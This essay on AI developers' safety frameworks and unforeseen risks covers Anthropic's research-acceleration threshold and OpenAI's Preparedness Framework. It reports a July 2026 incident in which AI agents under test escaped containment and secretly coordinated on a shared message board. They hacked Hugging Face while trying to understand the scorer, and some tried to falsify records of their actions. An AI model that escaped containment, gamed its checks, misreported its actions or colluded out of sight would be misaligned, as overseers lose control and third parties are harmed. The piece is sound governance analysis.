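Anyone who had read the old wording as being about productivity therefore lost a much earlier warning. On its public page, Anthropic wrote that the April amendments did not significantly change the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it wrote much the same but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to reflect the company's underlying intent. Anthropic may well have meant progress all along, but outsiders can only compare the wording.

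The definition lasted three months. In discussion, somebody raised the case of a company whose progress was steady or slowing, but much faster than it would have been without AI tools. For example, if progress has long run at 10 points a year and computing power becomes scarce, the pace might fall to 5 without AI tools but stay at 10 with them. It is unclear whether AI has then doubled the rate of progress.

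In July 2026 Anthropic answered no. To meet the threshold, progress must now run at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. In the example, the pace would have to reach 20. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend may well stay steady, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". A critic could reply that if computing power became plentiful again, the pace might jump to 20 without any improvement in the tools. The company can declare the threshold met based on what it expects, so it could still act in time, but only if it foresees the jump.

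This amendment is the best candidate in the changelog for an unforeseen contingency. The drafters do not seem to have considered the case, and their wording did not settle it. But they had missed an awkward combination of trends rather than a new kind of harm, and somebody noticed it before the company had to act on it. This is about as good an example as supporters of easy revision could find. The amendment also made the threshold harder to reach, which would normally be suspicious, but Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so the change did not spare the company for long.

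### METR's reviews

Outsiders have twice examined how Anthropic applied this threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate because the staff survey Anthropic cited was too small and too coarse to reveal much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate research fully.

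METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its later tests showed that the model could not do research in key domains. Anthropic's policy already covered dramatic acceleration, so its drafters had foreseen that possibility, but the people writing the risk report overlooked it. More foresight in the policy would not have prevented that mistake.

The August report used a coverage date of 15 July, a week after the latest definition took effect. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that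 one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's November finding that the July models had plausibly crossed the line is weaker than it may sound. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by July. The more serious criticism is that readers could not tell from the public wording how close the judgement was.

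The difference between 1.97 and 2 is in any case tiny compared with the uncertainty. In a separate assessment published the same day, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. They calculate that AI by itself was then making progress about 1.7 times as fast. If Anthropic's rule had required AI alone to double the pace, these figures would have put the company below the threshold. The actual rule only requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation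 and did not see the redacted evidence.)

The baseline also leaves room for judgement. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI. If that is right and the faster pace lasted long enough, that pace becomes part of the baseline that later progress has to double. A company that credits past gains to more computing power or staff therefore makes the threshold harder to reach. It may be right to do so, but the people who decide have a stake in the answer.

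Outsiders without access to the unreleased models could not have applied the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with ability jumping once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise improving at the old rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Adding the most recent of these raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

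### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn, and its prospectus went through three versions in 15 days. On 26 October, according to Zinner, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the research threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall pace and expected progress, and deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

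Without the clause on expectations, Anthropic would probably have had to wait for measurements to show that the pace of progress had doubled. These measurements lag behind the research, so by the time they show a doubling, the company has been working at the new pace for months. The drafters foresaw this problem, and Anthropic used the clause as intended, in a document where the admission might put off investors. This counts in favour of the policy and the people applying it.

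A forecast is even harder to check than a measurement, though. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw the forecasts, but they were among the material it could not publish. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the page where it logs policy changes, so anyone relying on that page would not have known that the company had met its most demanding threshold.

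The determination also revealed a gap between the research threshold and some of Anthropic's firmer promises. Those promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic met it through its overall pace and its expectations. The day before the determination, the company had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

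The promise for a company in the lead can still apply here, because it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". It is less clear whether Anthropic needs an outside review, which is required when a heavily redacted risk report covers highly capable models. On a strict reading Anthropic may not have any such models yet, but on a looser reading the models responsible for the faster pace should count. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and under its policy the Responsible Scaling Officer decides which reading is right.

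## What OpenAI's framework had not provided for in 2026

OpenAI's record is a harder test than Anthropic's because OpenAI had a serious failure that its framework, then fifteen months old, did not describe. In July 2026, during an internal security test, hundreds of AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What the 2025 text covered

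OpenAI used its five criteria to choose three "tracked" categories of ability, each with two thresholds.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training real help in making known weapons | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal |
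| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Automates research fully, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, security controls applied while OpenAI was developing the model. They included isolating computing jobs from one another and giving each only the access it needed. Unlike at the Critical level, OpenAI could delay most other safeguards until release or, for those against a cyber-capable model's own misbehaviour, until "large-scale internal deployment".

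OpenAI promised to study five more abilities, which it called "research categories": long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), undermining safeguards, replicating without human help, deliberately doing badly in tests, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. It listed a "potential response" to each.

OpenAI's 2023 framework had ranked long-range autonomy higher, tracking it as part of a category called Model Autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI split that category and kept only self-improvement on the tracked list, because it considered the threat models for the other parts too immature. In the same revision it gave less priority to safety drills and more to continuous attempts to defeat its own safeguards.

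### The July incident

The test measured whether models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part.

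Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody had instructed them to target the company.

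The agents' motive for breaking into another company seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They had quickly found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. They also understood that OpenAI had never built such a check. OpenAI gives a simpler account, in which the agents were looking for solutions online. The outside account by Wijk and colleagues is more detailed, but they had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts.

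Faulty test questions contributed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet, which an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in the same security test using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. When the service failed under the load a week later, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, closed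 the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents began communicating by a new route the next day.

The attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems, and connected the two events the next day.

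### Testing the framework clause by clause

| What happened | Place in the 2025 framework | Response the framework called for |
|---|---|---|
| Models broke into defended systems | Tracked, under cybersecurity | Security controls during development; protections against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Agents escaped their test environment | Named as a danger of High cyber ability combined with long-range autonomy | Nothing beyond the general rules for High |
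| Agents carried out a long attack without human direction | Research category: long-range autonomy | A report on safeguards against misalignment, as a "potential response" |
| Agents tried to falsify records of their own actions | Close to a research category: undermining safeguards | Safeguards that withstand the behaviour, as a "potential response" |
| Hundreds of separate agents organised themselves | Absent | None |
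| A safety test caused the harm | Absent | None |

OpenAI had foreseen much of this. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached High for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*), so the security controls applied to it. Yet OpenAI had given many of the computing jobs the same login to the shared service, and agents used that login to set up their first message board. Sharing a login this way is hard to reconcile with a rule that each job should have only the access it needs, so to that extent OpenAI had a suitable clause but applied it poorly.

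The clause on large-scale internal deployment is badly worded. Only a few employees used the research prototype, but the test involved tens of thousands of agents, so the deployment could be considered either small or large. If the test counted as large-scale deployment, OpenAI should have had protections against misbehaviour in place. If it did not, the framework required none at that stage. The drafters were probably thinking of staff using a model for their work.

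OpenAI's framework required little in response to attempts to falsify records, because it had put the general behaviour in a research category and attached only a potential response to it. This is true whichever account of the attempts is right. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the records that its scorers and monitors rely on.

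Coordination between separate agents is the most likely example of a danger the drafters never imagined. The framework's nearest wording, "colluding with oversight models", describes a model winning over its supervisor. The thresholds also concern what a single model can do. On the message board, agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some of them ran experiments that risked failing their own task, so testing one agent at a time would have underestimated what the group could do.

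The missing rule about testing is more surprising, because the framework covers tests at length. OpenAI normally tests a model, decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and then chooses safeguards. It also wants testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses and to give it the best available tools. This makes sense for measuring ability, but it means that OpenAI runs a model in its most dangerous form before it has assessed the danger and chosen safeguards. The framework did allow OpenAI to apply its rules earlier in development if its forecasts justified this, but in this case the forecasts were too low. Constantin reported that the prototype had no monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

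OpenAI's other framework came slightly closer to covering models under test. The version it published in May 2026 applies in some cases to models used only inside the company, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. But it too refers to models OpenAI has deployed, and a model under test may not count as deployed. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

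OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that it was exactly what people had predicted, "on more levels at once" than he had been considering. These views are compatible, because the framework's drafters may not have thought of such an attack in April 2025 even though others had. But by the time testing resumed on 7 July 2026, people inside OpenAI had seen the message board, so the company as a whole could no longer call the attack unforeseen. It lacked a way to get the observation to the people in charge. OpenAI admits that the importance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents.

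The framework's scope is a separate limit. The break-in fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and a defender could fairly say that the framework was meant for larger disasters. But the break-in involved the failure of containment that OpenAI had warned could compromise its control of every other risk.

Between late July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google also acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests.

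### OpenAI's response

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research prototype. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, restricted the model's network access and halted any work that did not meet the new controls, while testing continued. The framework required roughly this, since a model forecast to reach Critical needed extra safeguards during development.

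On 18 August OpenAI cited the incident and the evidence about Astra as two signs of growing risk, and announced that it would rewrite the framework. It also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Although no rule required it to, OpenAI made its new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin reported that the monitoring would use about 20% extra computing power, which is a substantial amount.

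OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. It had written in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so. OpenAI has still not filled in the entry for Critical safeguards that it left open in 2025, so readers have to infer from its other publications which safeguards it considers sufficient.

A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to the company's November account. When agents had reached the internet during training in May, the training had continued. OpenAI had become much more cautious in those four months, but the text of its framework had not changed.

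During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. It described a full safety case as something to aim for, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A summary by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn sets out the main requirements:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
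- Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, staff must immediately activate a plan for pausing all affected training.
- After a serious incident, OpenAI investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's account of 18 November, says OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. Work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

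OpenAI had promised to review its 2025 framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. If one took place, it did not produce a new version, and the 2025 framework was apparently still in force in early December. OpenAI's latest proposal is for thresholds that all leading developers would share, with the first check based on how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

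OpenAI has therefore adopted safeguards that its framework does not include. Many of the most important are in guidelines and announcements, and the framework's procedure for changes does not obviously apply to those. If OpenAI later relaxed the rule about internet access, for example, it might not have to amend the framework or take the change to its Safety Advisory Group.

### Whether another kind of commitment would have helped

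A stricter framework could have made a difference only if its rules did not depend on how capable OpenAI thought the model was. A rule to monitor every test would have covered the prototype even if staff had placed it below the capability level at which a narrower rule required monitoring. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on some of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also found that the models were less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside their task when run with the product's usual software and instructions. These experiments were preliminary, and using those instructions in a test might hide the ability the test is meant to measure. Monitoring does not have this drawback if someone outside the test reads the alerts.

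The drafters could also have required staff to stop any test in which agents exceeded their limits, and not to restart it until they could explain what had happened. Such a rule would have applied on 27 June, eleven days before agents began using the new message board. The restart condition matters more than the requirement to stop, since OpenAI did stop after the July outage but restarted within two days without its leaders understanding how the agents were communicating. The drafters could have written this rule in 2025 without imagining hundreds of agents cooperating. It would have delayed work whenever an alert turned out to be harmless, but for far less time than the weeks OpenAI later paused.

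A promise about outcomes would have covered the break-in only if its threshold for harm was low enough. The break-in would not have violated a promise to prevent only severe harm as OpenAI defines it, but it would clearly have violated a promise that OpenAI's models would not enter other people's systems without permission, whatever route the agents took. Unauthorized entry is also easier to verify than a small probability of catastrophe, because the victim notices it. Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI did, although it took evidence from both companies to establish who was responsible.

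Such a promise would not have helped the staff on call decide what to do in June. Its effect would have depended on whether fear of the consequences led OpenAI to invest more in containment beforehand. If OpenAI had also needed a convincing argument that its test environment was secure, the events of May would have weakened that argument, provided the people writing it knew about them.

Changing who had the final say, or residual right to decide, would probably have made less difference, because nobody can use that right without knowing there is a decision to make. Staff on call decided to let the test continue, and the leaders responsible for such incidents did not understand what the agents were doing. A board committee with a veto over every release would not have been asked whether to continue the test, because nobody was proposing to release the prototype.

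Some of the September guidelines address this, but not all of them would have helped. The automatic pause takes effect only if nobody acknowledges an alert, and in June staff acknowledged the alert, investigated it and judged that the test could go on. The plan for pausing when a safety case may no longer hold fits those events better, though the guidelines were written for training runs and the July attack came from an evaluation. Vetoes for senior leaders would have helped little if all of them had underestimated the model. The dissent report is more promising because its author has to look for mistakes in the team's assumptions. A colleague who had read the records from May might have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated were leaving each other notes.

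## What a framework should require when a risk is missing from it

When OpenAI's staff noticed agents using a message board in June 2026, their framework had no instruction for what they had found, and they had to act before anybody could write one. The four views differ most over this interval between noticing a new danger and amending the text. Drafters can cover it with one of three rules:

- **The proceeding rule:** the developer may carry on with anything the text does not forbid.
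- **The assessment rule:** the developer may carry on, but it must assess any serious risk it learns of, listed or not, and act on the result.
- **The holding rule:** the developer must stop until a named body decides what to do, and the body must decide by a deadline.

### What holding costs and saves

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer finds that a new model has an ability its framework does not mention. The ability is dangerous with probability p, and if it is, releasing the model does harm of 100. Holding the model back for a review causes a loss of 3. The review misses one danger in five, so a fifth of the expected harm remains.

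Releasing the model at once costs 100p on average, and holding it costs 3 + 20p. Holding is therefore better if

100p > 3 + 20p, or equivalently p > 3 / 80 = 3.75%.

Releasing has the lower expected loss when p is 2% (2, compared with 3.4 for holding), but holding has the lower expected loss when p is 10% (5, compared with 10 for releasing). If the review is slower or weaker, p has to be higher before holding is the better choice.

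| Review | Average cost of holding | Holding is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 3 + 20p | 3.75% |
| Misses nothing | 3 | 3% |
| Takes twice as long, so holding costs 6 | 6 + 20p | 7.5% |
| Misses half of all dangers | 3 + 50p | 6% |
| Takes twice as long and misses half | 6 + 50p | 12% |
| Also rejects one harmless ability in ten, at a loss of 20 | 5 + 18p | 6.1% |

The size of the harm matters even more. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the original review would be worth waiting for at any probability above 0.375%.

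This calculation is less demanding than a payoff-based contract, because the staff already know about the ability and only have to judge whether p is above or below a few percent.

### Assessing a risk without stopping

Under the assessment rule, the developer releases the model while running the same review, and withdraws the model if the review finds a danger. The result depends on how much of the harm comes before the review ends. If a quarter does, the public suffers 25p during the review and a fifth of the remaining 75p afterwards, for a total of 40p. Holding is then better only if p is above 15%.

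| Share of the harm that comes before the review ends | Average cost of releasing and assessing | Holding is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24p | 75% |
| 25% | 40p | 15% |
| 50% | 60p | 7.5% |
| All of it | 100p | 3.75% |

The last row applies to irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, where an assessment that finishes afterward cannot prevent harm. The first row applies to harm that builds up slowly from a product the company can switch off, where holding is rarely worthwhile. A framework could therefore require a hold before irreversible steps and an assessment in other cases.

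A slow review makes it riskier to carry on in the meantime, though slowness is a common objection to holding. If harm arrives at a steady rate, a review that takes twice as long doubles both the loss from holding and the harm done during the review if the developer carries on. In the second row, doubling the review time would raise the loss from holding to 6 and the share of early harm to 50%, leaving the break-even probability at 15%.

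Drafters also have to decide what happens if the body misses its deadline. Suppose this happens one time in four. If the hold then lapses, the model is released without a review, and the average cost is 3 + 40p. If the hold continues for a second period, and the body then decides, the average cost is 3.75 + 20p. Continuing is better if p is above 3.75%, the same threshold as before, so a hold that was worth starting is also worth extending, provided that the second review costs no more and is as good as the first would have been.

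### OpenAI's texts

OpenAI (2023) conceded in the first draft of its Preparedness Framework that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It had tried to find the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it "could reasonably envision". The team watching for unknown risks could propose a new category in its monthly report by supplying draft wording and the evidence for and against.

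However, the limits on release and further development depended on a model's score in the listed categories, so OpenAI could have released a model while a proposal for a new category was waiting for a decision. The draft therefore combined the rule on proceeding with a duty to look for new risks.

A risk can also disappear from a list. The 2023 draft tracked persuasion as one of four categories, but the 2025 framework did not track it. It returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and gives severity levels only for the other three categories.

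OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines its subject as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", such as an incident with more than 50 deaths. The word "including" leaves room for unlisted risks, but the definition "currently addresses" four categories, and OpenAI sets thresholds only for those. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting the risk, which is useful preparation for reopening a decision. It reassesses the framework at least once a year, taking account of new abilities and incidents at other companies. It does not say that it will withhold anything while it decides whether to add a category.

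### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, comes closest to the assessment rule. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Overview* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission was due to start enforcing the rules, with powers that include recalling models.

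Companies that sign the Code must assess four specified risks, the same four that OpenAI now lists. They must also compile "a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic", starting from five very broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider near misses and relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel, so an outsider can raise a danger that the company has not thought of or would prefer not to mention. Tests must include open-ended work to find "unexpected behaviours", and METR (2025) put a similar requirement into an example framework based on the Code.

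The Code, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists models "colluding" with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. Three months earlier, OpenAI had adopted a framework with no rule for agents that organise themselves. A long list of possible risk sources can evidently include dangers that a company's own list omits. But it does not guarantee that the company will act on them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months after the company published a framework meant to satisfy the Code.

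A company that has signed may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this process repeats until the model reaches an acceptable level "across all identified risks". A risk that nobody has identified therefore does not stop the company from going ahead.

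The Code treats the interval differently depending on what has changed. A company that plans to release a modified model must finish any reassessment before the release, which amounts to a hold. If it learns something that undermines its case for a model already on the market, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report. It must act once it finds the risk unacceptable, but the Code does not clearly require a hold while it is still assessing the risk. This makes some sense because delaying an upgrade is usually less disruptive than withdrawing a product people depend on. But a released model that poses a fast-spreading danger may need a hold more than a planned upgrade does.

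The Code also lets the company, rather than an outside body, judge whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the company's report, normally by the time of release. The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents to the AI Office, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but no fixed deadline for deciding what to do about a new danger.

The experts who led the drafting recognized that the Code would become outdated. They recommended regular updates, for example every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. They also warned that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development, and asked for a unit to do so.

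### California's SB 53

California's legislature chose a closed definition. In the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
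- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A framework that ignored every other way a disaster could happen would still comply. The second item partly makes up for this because it describes what a model does without specifying how. But harm spread over many small incidents falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2027 a state department must recommend changes each year to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but the legislature did not ask it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

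Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and describe "any criteria that trigger updates". These criteria could include the discovery of an unlisted danger, but the law does not require this. After a "material modification", developers must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define that term.

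The duty to justify applies only to changes, so a developer that learns of a new danger and leaves its framework alone doesn't have to explain why. The penalties may even encourage this. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so every rule it adds is another it can be fined for breaking. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk discourages such omissions, but only for risks that fall within the definition of catastrophic risk.

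### How contract law treats unforeseen events

Contract law usually responds to an unforeseen event by releasing a party from a promise. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, a seller who fails to deliver is not in breach if an event has made delivery impracticable and both sides had assumed that the event would not happen. The official commentary gives wars, embargoes and crop failures as examples. An ordinary rise in costs does not excuse the seller, because a fixed price is meant partly to protect against it.

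Many civil-law countries have a doctrine of hardship, which can lead to new contract terms. Under Article 1195 of the French Civil Code, a party can ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change has made its promise excessively expensive to keep and it had not accepted that risk. It must keep performing during the talks. If they fail, a judge can revise the contract or end it.

These doctrines help the party that made the promise, which in a framework is the developer. But a newly discovered danger is normally a reason for the developer to do more. The French rule that a party must keep performing its obligations during renegotiation is more useful here than the excuse. A developer could similarly promise to keep its existing safeguards running while it rewrites its framework, though this would not settle whether it may release a model that the old text never covered.

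Courts have also decided what "unforeseen" means. In one US case, a company had a contract to cut timber on federal land, and the government cancelled it after a fire on the neighbouring property. The court upheld the cancellation, asking whether the parties had considered such damage, not whether they should have. In a safety framework, this test would reward a developer for not looking for risks. California and OpenAI use "foreseeable", which is stricter because it also covers dangers that a careful company would have thought of.

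### When a court should void a contract

Contracts would be worthless if courts released people from their promises after every surprise. In *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite worked out when a court should release people because of an event that the contract could not have described in advance.

In their model, a risk-averse seller agrees to make a part for a buyer. An exceptional event may make the part far more expensive to produce. The court cannot observe the seller's costs, but it can see how large the risk was. If it voids the contract, the two sides negotiate a new price and still trade, which protects the seller from a ruinous loss. But the seller has the stronger position in that negotiation, so a buyer who invested beforehand loses the return on her investment.

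Anderlini and colleagues proved that a court should void the contract only if the risk exceeds a certain size. Novelty is a poor test because almost any event has some feature that nobody foresaw. Their example is a clause excusing delays due to any cause beyond a party's reasonable control. Half an inch of snow is beyond anyone's control and may slow a truck, but a court would not excuse a late delivery because of it.

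The more often the court intervenes, the weaker the buyer's incentive to invest. Suppose she can choose a level of investment e between 0 and 1, which adds 10e to the value of the part and costs 5e². If the court always upholds the contract, she chooses 1, for a net gain of 5. If it upholds the contract 90% of the time, she expects to keep 90% of the return, so she chooses 0.9 and the gain falls only to 4.95. If it upholds the contract half the time, she chooses 0.5 and the gain is 3.75.

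A catch-all clause in a safety framework should likewise depend on the size of the possible harm. Nearly every new AI model does something its developer did not predict, so a clause that applied to anything new would stop work constantly, and people would invest less in products that might never reach the market. A clause that applied only to possible disasters would interrupt work much less often and discourage much less investment. The comparison is limited because the court in the contract model wants the best result for both parties, whereas a developer applying the clause to itself has an interest in finding the harm too small to trigger it.

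In the model, a ruling also sets a precedent that affects future contracts, because people learn from it which events will count. A narrow ruling affects fewer contracts than a broad one. If the body that decides on holds published its reasons, developers could better predict its decisions and plan for them.

### Making the informed party speak

A rule that takes effect only when someone notices a danger gives that person a reason to keep quiet. In the worked example, suppose p is 10% and the developer would bear only 10 of the 100 in harm. If it reports the danger, it loses 3 from the hold and expects to lose another 0.2 from dangers that the review misses. If it says nothing, it expects to lose 1. The developer therefore expects to lose 2.2 less by staying silent, although holding would reduce everyone's combined expected loss by 5.

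In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with terms that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party speaks up to avoid them. They called such terms penalty defaults. Lawyers had generally assumed that courts should fill gaps with the terms most parties would have chosen.

The standard example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (Adler, 1999) calls it the prototype of such a rule. The owners of a mill sent a broken crankshaft by carrier to an engineer to be copied. The carrier was late, the mill stood idle, and the owners sued for their lost profits. They lost because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill would stop without the shaft. Under this rule, a customer who could suffer unusually high losses has a reason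 to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

For a framework, a penalty default could be a ban on releasing any model with a substantial new ability until the developer has described the ability's dangers and explained how it will deal with them. The ban would apply automatically, so it would not penalise the developer for reporting a danger, as a ban triggered by such reports would. It would also give the developer some reason to search for dangers it does not yet know of, although the developer could still submit a superficial analysis. Environmental regulators already use similar rules. Bradley Karkkainen, in the *Florida State University Law Review* (Volume 33, Number 3), describes "regulatory penalty defaults", which apply only if a company fails to make satisfactory arrangements of its own.

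Economists and lawyers dispute how well penalty defaults work. In the same issue, Maskin questioned whether they have a theoretical rationale, and Ayres defended them. Courts tend to read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, which should give insurers an incentive to write clearly. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, points out that this incentive is weak in practice if the penalty falls equally on an insurer's competitors and customers end up paying for it.

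A law that held back every AI developer's models in the same way could have this weakness, because no developer would fall behind its rivals by staying silent. A hold in one company's own framework would put more pressure on that company, but the company can delete the hold.

The other option is to fine the company for concealment. Suppose the company in the example pays a fine whenever a danger it concealed turns out to be real. The danger is real one time in ten, so the fine must exceed 22 to outweigh the 2.2 the company saves by staying silent. If the harm of 100 stands for $1 billion, the fine must exceed $220 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Someone would also have to prove what the company knew.

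### Which rule each view would choose

People who want the framework to specify who decides would choose the holding rule, because it is the only one of the three that does so for an unlisted danger. They would care most about who appoints the body that decides, whether the developer can remove its powers, and whether employees can take a concern to it directly.

Supporters of promises about outcomes would choose the assessment rule. Like a payoff-based contract, a duty to assess any risk of severe harm defines the danger by its size without specifying its cause. These supporters could accept a hold where an assessment would come too late to affect the outcome.

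Supporters of easy revision would probably also choose the assessment rule, followed by a quick amendment. Karnofsky doubts the value of pausing when tests cannot show whether a risk is low or high, and his doubts would apply to most holds, because tests nearly always leave this unclear when a danger is first noticed. But he worries mainly about long, open-ended pauses, so a two-week hold before an irreversible step would be easier to reconcile with his argument. The proceeding rule suits supporters of easy revision only if amendments come quickly, and OpenAI's promised rewrite did not.

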